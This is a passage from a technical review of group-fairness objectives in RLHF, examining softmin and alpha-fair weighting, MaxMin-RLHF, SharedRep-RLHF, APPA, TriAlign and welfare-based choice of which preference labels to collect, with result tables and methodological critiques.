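These are the softmin weights for the groups' average utilities so far, at temperature 1/(ηT). With η = 0.1, the temperature is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 1,000. As long as one group stays behind, its share of the weight keeps growing, so the developer can approach maximin without choosing a final τ.

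Like a running average of the utilities, this reduces noise but adds lag. A group that was worst off for hundreds of rounds keeps a high weight after it has caught up, so the policy can overshoot.

Pulling the weights back towards the population weights limits this memory. If each round uses

$$q_g \;\propto\; q_g^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,w_g^{\,\eta\tau}\,e^{-\eta U_g},$$

the weights settle at the softmin's own weights for temperature τ, and η controls only how fast they respond. Setting η = 1/τ removes the memory and gives the softmin weights immediately.

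Luo and colleagues prefer to recalculate the weights because learned multipliers go out of date when clients miss rounds. In their breast-cancer test, the softmax method reached a lower loss than a method with a learned multiplier, with a similar constraint violation. That multiplier balanced the objective against the constraint rather than weighting the clients, so the result is only indirect evidence about learning group weights.

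## Experiments with utility-dependent weights in language models

Experiments on language models have tested several objectives related to the alpha-fair one. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) maximizes the lowest group utility, which is the limit of the alpha-fair objective as α goes to infinity. *APPA* uses weights close to those of a softmin. *TriAlign* adds a logarithm, as the alpha-fair objective does at α = 1, but applies it before averaging. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the alpha-fair sum itself, but to choose which labels to collect rather than to train the policy.

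### Separate reward models and the maximin rule

MaxMin-RLHF first fits a reward model for each group. If the developer doesn't know each labeler's group, the method assigns each labeler to the reward model that best fits their choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the policy by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest utility and taking a training step on that group's reward alone, giving that group a weight of one and the others zero.

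Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with three pairs of user groups that GPT-4 simulated. They compared it with policies trained on one pooled reward model, using data in which the first group outnumbered the second by up to ten to one. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with the starting model's answers. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

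| Pair | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| | Second | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 | First | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| | Second | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | First | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| | Second | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1:1 column is the fair comparison. In that column, its advantage ranges from 0.8 to 8 percentage points. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, although all six favor MaxMin-RLHF.

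The maximin rule probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Both groups did better, so the average rose, but a policy trained on the average of accurate rewards should already have the highest average. The pooled reward model was clearly inaccurate. For the first pair, it predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time with equal data and 42 per cent at a ratio of 10:1, which is worse than guessing. To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers would have to train another policy on the plain average of the separate reward models.

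Separate reward models also need enough data from each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20 per cent before the minority's scores came close to the majority's. Their remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model:

$$r_g(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\,v_g .$$

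Here φ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response, $B$ is a matrix learned from everyone's comparisons, and $v_g$ measures how much each shared trait matters to group $g$. The policy still maximizes the lowest utility, so any difference from MaxMin-RLHF comes from the reward estimates.

They tested both methods on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics and single-turn dialogue, in which the model answers one message. GPT-2 wrote the film reviews, for which the majority wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted positive sentiment. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the mathematics questions, for which the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score on reviews and mathematics. The last row shows the scores of a maximin policy trained on the true rewards.

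| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | | | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate models were better once the minority supplied 15 per cent of the data. The mathematics scores don't rise steadily with the minority's share, and the reported errors of at most 0.004 are too small to explain this. Differences between training runs may be larger than the gaps between some of the rows. These comparisons cover only the minority's scores, so they don't show how sharing traits affected the average.

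Reward error has a large effect on the minority's score. With a 20 per cent minority, replacing the separate review models with the true rewards would raise that score by 0.135 without changing the objective.

The theory behind the method is less convincing. Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for each group's reward that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however few comparisons come from that group. But the method can learn $v_g$ only from group $g$'s own comparisons, so the bound can't hold for a group that supplied none.

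They also prove a result about identifying the worst-off group, which they take to be the group whose own optimal policy is the most random, as measured by entropy. The number of extra comparisons needed grows as one over the fourth power of the entropy gap between that group and the next.

This depends on where the zero of each group's rewards is set. In the running example, group 2's own optimal policy is the more random one. Adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards leaves that policy unchanged, but makes group 1 the worse-off group under every policy. The later version of the paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026), acknowledges that comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a constant, and relies on the linear form of the reward to make groups comparable. But a linear reward still allows the counterexample if one of the features is constant.

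### Softmin weights from past scores

MaxMin-RLHF gives weight to only one group at each step. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried a smoother rule, which the same team developed further in APPA. The groups are countries, and APPA also uses demographic groups within the United States. Each group keeps its survey data private. A small fixed model predicts how the group would answer a question, and the language model must either predict the distribution of answers or rank them. The group's reward measures how close the language model's output is to the group's answers.

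Both studies give group $g$ the weight

$$a_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}},$$

where $h_g$ summarizes the group's past rewards. In APPA it is a running average in which each new batch counts for a fifth. The factor $e^{1/0.1}$ cancels, which leaves exactly the softmin weights at τ = 0.1 for groups with equal population weights. For each response, the policy then receives the reward

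$$\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{a_g r_g}\Big)\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_g a_g r_g ,$$

where $N$ is the number of groups and the approximation holds when the weights are small. Training therefore roughly follows the softmin of expected rewards, not an alpha-fair objective.

Because the weights already sum to one, dividing by $N$ makes the combined reward about $N$ times smaller than the plain average. If ten groups all have a reward of 0.8, the average is 0.8 but the formula gives 0.08. With the same β, the KL penalty is then effectively ten times as strong. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the rule switches to the plain average, and the penalty suddenly weakens. Both studies rescale the rewards in each batch, but this restores the balance only if they do it before subtracting the penalty.

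APPA compares three rules on models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average score across groups, followed by the score of the worst-off group.

| Task | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, predicting | Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
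| Countries, ranking | Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, ranking | Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

When the models predicted the answers of US groups, the worst-off group scored higher under APPA than under the average rule, by 0.019 with Gemma and 0.017 with Llama. With Qwen, the minimum rule had a higher average score than APPA (0.823 versus 0.780).

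APPA's headline figure is a 28 per cent improvement for the worst-off group over the average rule, from 0.359 to 0.461, with Gemma on ranking by country. But Gemma scored 0.434 before any training, so the average rule had made that group worse off, and APPA improved on the original model by only 6 per cent. In the US ranking task, supervised training alone gave the worst-off group 0.318 with Gemma and 0.239 with Qwen, slightly more than APPA did.

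APPA had a higher average than the average rule in eight of the table's nine rows. A policy trained successfully to maximize the average shouldn't score lower on it, so training with the average rule probably stopped short of the optimum, or the difference in reward scale affected the results.

The worst-off score also improved less in the task with the larger weights. When Gemma predicted countries' answers, the final gap between the average and worst-off scores was 0.018. At τ = 0.1, that gap gives a group at the worst-off score only 1.2 times the weight of a group at the average, yet the worst-off score was 0.031 higher than under the average rule. In the US ranking task, the gap was 0.188, which gives a group at the worst-off score 6.6 times the weight of one at the average, but the worst-off score was only 0.006 higher. The groups' preferences may conflict more in the US task, but the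 pattern is still hard to explain if the weights caused most of the gains.

The minimum rule is also a weak test of maximin because it optimizes per-response welfare, the lowest group reward for each response. The reported worst-off score is instead the lowest of the groups' average rewards over all questions.

The earlier federated evaluation provides even less evidence about adaptive weights. Its adaptive rule switches to the plain average when a fairness index reaches 0.9, and with two of the reward measures the index was already 0.97 or higher before reinforcement learning began. For those two measures, the adaptive rule was the same as the average rule unless the index fell below 0.9 during training.

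In the ranking task, with a reward that gives more credit for placing the top answers correctly, the adaptive rule had a higher mean score than the average rule (0.61 against 0.58) but a lower worst-off score (0.45 against 0.47). The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the worst-off score, but its table lists it as the mean.

### What a fairness index can hide

APPA uses the same fairness index as Srewa and colleagues. For each question, both divide the standard deviation of the groups' rewards by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, $c$. The index is the average of $1/(1+c^2)$ over questions, so it equals one when every group gets the same reward on each question.

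Multiplying every reward by the same factor doesn't change the index. If two groups both have a reward of 0.1, the index is 1, while rewards of 1 and 0.8 give 0.988. A developer who maximized the index would choose the first outcome, although both groups prefer the second. In the federated evaluation, the index reached 1.00 on a measure that counts only exactly correct rankings, although the model ranked the answers correctly for each group about 28 per cent of the time.

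The index can also rise when the worst-off group gains nothing. When Gemma predicted countries' answers, the index rose from 0.970 under the average rule to 0.9995 under the minimum rule, but the worst-off country's score fell slightly.

The index can even rank policies differently from the gap between groups' overall scores. After supervised training, Gemma's worst-off country was only 0.007 below the average, a smaller gap than under any of the three rules, yet the index was lower, at 0.940. The index measures inequality within each question, while overall scores let a country's good results on some questions offset bad results on others. A developer who cares about whole-policy welfare should therefore look at the average and the lowest utility.

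### A logarithm applied to each return

In TriAlign, the prompt includes the user's social group, so each group gets its own answer. The aim is to adapt the answer's style to the user without affecting its correctness. To create training data, up to eight simulated users from different groups ask the same question. The model answers each of them, receives feedback on where its answers conflict, and tries again, for up to four rounds.

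A group's return $R_g$ rewards correct answers and a suitable style. It also includes a penalty when the group's correctness differs from the average across groups. With $m$ groups, TriAlign maximizes

$$\frac1m\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_g \big(R_g+\kappa\log(R_g+\epsilon)\big)\Big],$$

where κ sets the strength of the logarithm and ε is a small offset. This combines the utilitarian sum with the α = 1 objective. Because the logarithm is inside the expectation, the second part is per-response welfare, and no group's expected utility enters the weights.

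The training method makes the connection with group weights weaker still. It imitates stored answers, and gives each one the weight

$$e^{A/\beta}\,(Q+\epsilon)^{\kappa/\beta},$$

where $Q$ is the expected return after that answer and $A$ is the standardized difference between $Q$ and the average across groups. Suppose two groups' answers have expected returns of 1 and 0.3. With κ = β and a negligible ε, the second factor gives the better-off group's answer 3.3 times the weight of the other, and the first factor widens the gap. Alpha-fair weights at α = 1 would favour the worse-off group by the same ratio of 3.3. The exact optimum avoids this reversal by normalizing the probabilities for each prompt and group separately, but the training loss omits the normalizing constant.

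Even so, the logarithm helped in an ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on StereoSet, which tests for social stereotypes, and MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge. The table gives the average accuracy across groups, then the accuracy for the worst-off group.

| Version | StereoSet | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.317 / 0.217 | 0.767 / 0.714 |
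| TriAlign without the logarithm | 0.708 / 0.613 | 0.786 / 0.713 |
| TriAlign without the consistency penalty | 0.739 / 0.684 | 0.778 / 0.743 |
| Full TriAlign | 0.788 / 0.773 | 0.805 / 0.800 |

Adding the logarithm raised the worst-off group's accuracy by 0.160 on StereoSet and 0.087 on MMLU-Pro, while the average rose by 0.080 and 0.019. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between whole methods, because the other components stayed the same.

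But the logarithm may have helped by filtering out bad answers. If the model answers a question badly for every group, or well for every group, all the answers have the same $Q$, so $A$ is zero and the first factor is one. Without the logarithm, training therefore imitates these bad answers as much as the good ones. The second factor reduces the weight of the bad answers, which could improve accuracy even if it never favours a worse-off group.

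The ablation also mixes two settings, since its StereoSet figures come from prompts that state the preferred style and its MMLU-Pro figures come from prompts that don't. When the MMLU-Pro prompts did state the style, full TriAlign averaged 0.831 but had a worst-off score of 0.757, a larger gap than any trained or prompted alternative had. The tests covered six social groups of 20 simulated users each, and the scores are averages of two runs.

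### Deciding whose feedback to collect

Inaccurate reward data can hurt a group as much as unsuitable weights, so a developer can also use the welfare function to decide which data to improve. Ding and colleagues start with preference labels that a language model predicts from user profiles, then choose which ones to replace with human labels. A user's utility $U_i$ is one minus the average squared error of that user's labels, with human labels counted as error-free. The objective is the alpha-fair sum of $U_i + 0.5$ over users, written with the exponent ρ = 1 − α.

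The true error is unknown before anyone collects the human label, so the method estimates it from other language models. Suppose the original model gives response A a 90 per cent chance of being preferred, but the other models' average is 50 per cent. The expected squared error is

$$0.5\,(1-0.9)^2+0.5\,(0.9)^2=0.41 .$$

If all the models predict 60 per cent, it is 0.24. A method based only on how uncertain the predictions are would choose the second comparison, but this method chooses the first if the users are otherwise alike.

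With $M$ comparisons per user and an estimated error of $s$ on the label, replacing it raises welfare by approximately

$$\frac{s}{M}\,w_i\,(U_i+0.5)^{-\alpha}.$$

The last two factors are the user's endogenous weight. The method repeatedly picks the label with the largest gain and updates that user's utility. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the best set of labels under the estimated errors. Each label adds a fixed amount to one user's utility, and concavity makes later gains to the same user smaller, so choosing the largest gain at each step never rules out a better combination.

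The main experiments compare α = 0 with α = 6. The α = 6 setting also doubles the population weights of a randomly chosen tenth of the users. At α = 6, the offset of 0.5 reduces the weight ratio between users with utilities of 0.7 and 0.9 from 4.5 to 2.5.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimization, a standard method that doesn't use the welfare function. At α = 6, human labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average prediction quality between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The method also improved the labels of the worst-represented tenth of users. But the 75 to 86 per cent figure reflects the combined effect of the estimated errors, the exponent and the doubled weights. The "human" labels also came from existing datasets, some of them synthetic.

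### How widely researchers have varied α

Ding and colleagues vary the exponent to see how it changes who benefits from the labels, but they test only data collection. The other experiments cover only parts of the range. The MOPO experiments use α = 0.5 and the maximin rule, and the HATRPO and HAPPO experiments, which are on games, use values from 0.5 to 1.5. Bakker and colleagues compare welfare functions only as ways to choose among finished statements.

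APPA describes an earlier study by Chanwoo Park and colleagues (2024) that used five settings of an exponential rule to train a model to summarize text: the minimum, the average, the maximum and two intermediate settings. Only one of the intermediate settings favours worse-off groups, and it corresponds to a softmin at τ = 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this setting gives no group more than 2.7 times another's weight, so the study leaves the wide range between mild inequality aversion and maximin untested.

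None of these experiments trains one language model on the alpha-fair sum of group utilities at several finite values of α. A direct test would use the same reward models throughout. Changing α also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, so the test would adjust β so that each policy ended at a similar KL divergence from the reference. It would also need to record the groups' weights during training, to distinguish noisy or exploding weights from a real conflict between the groups.
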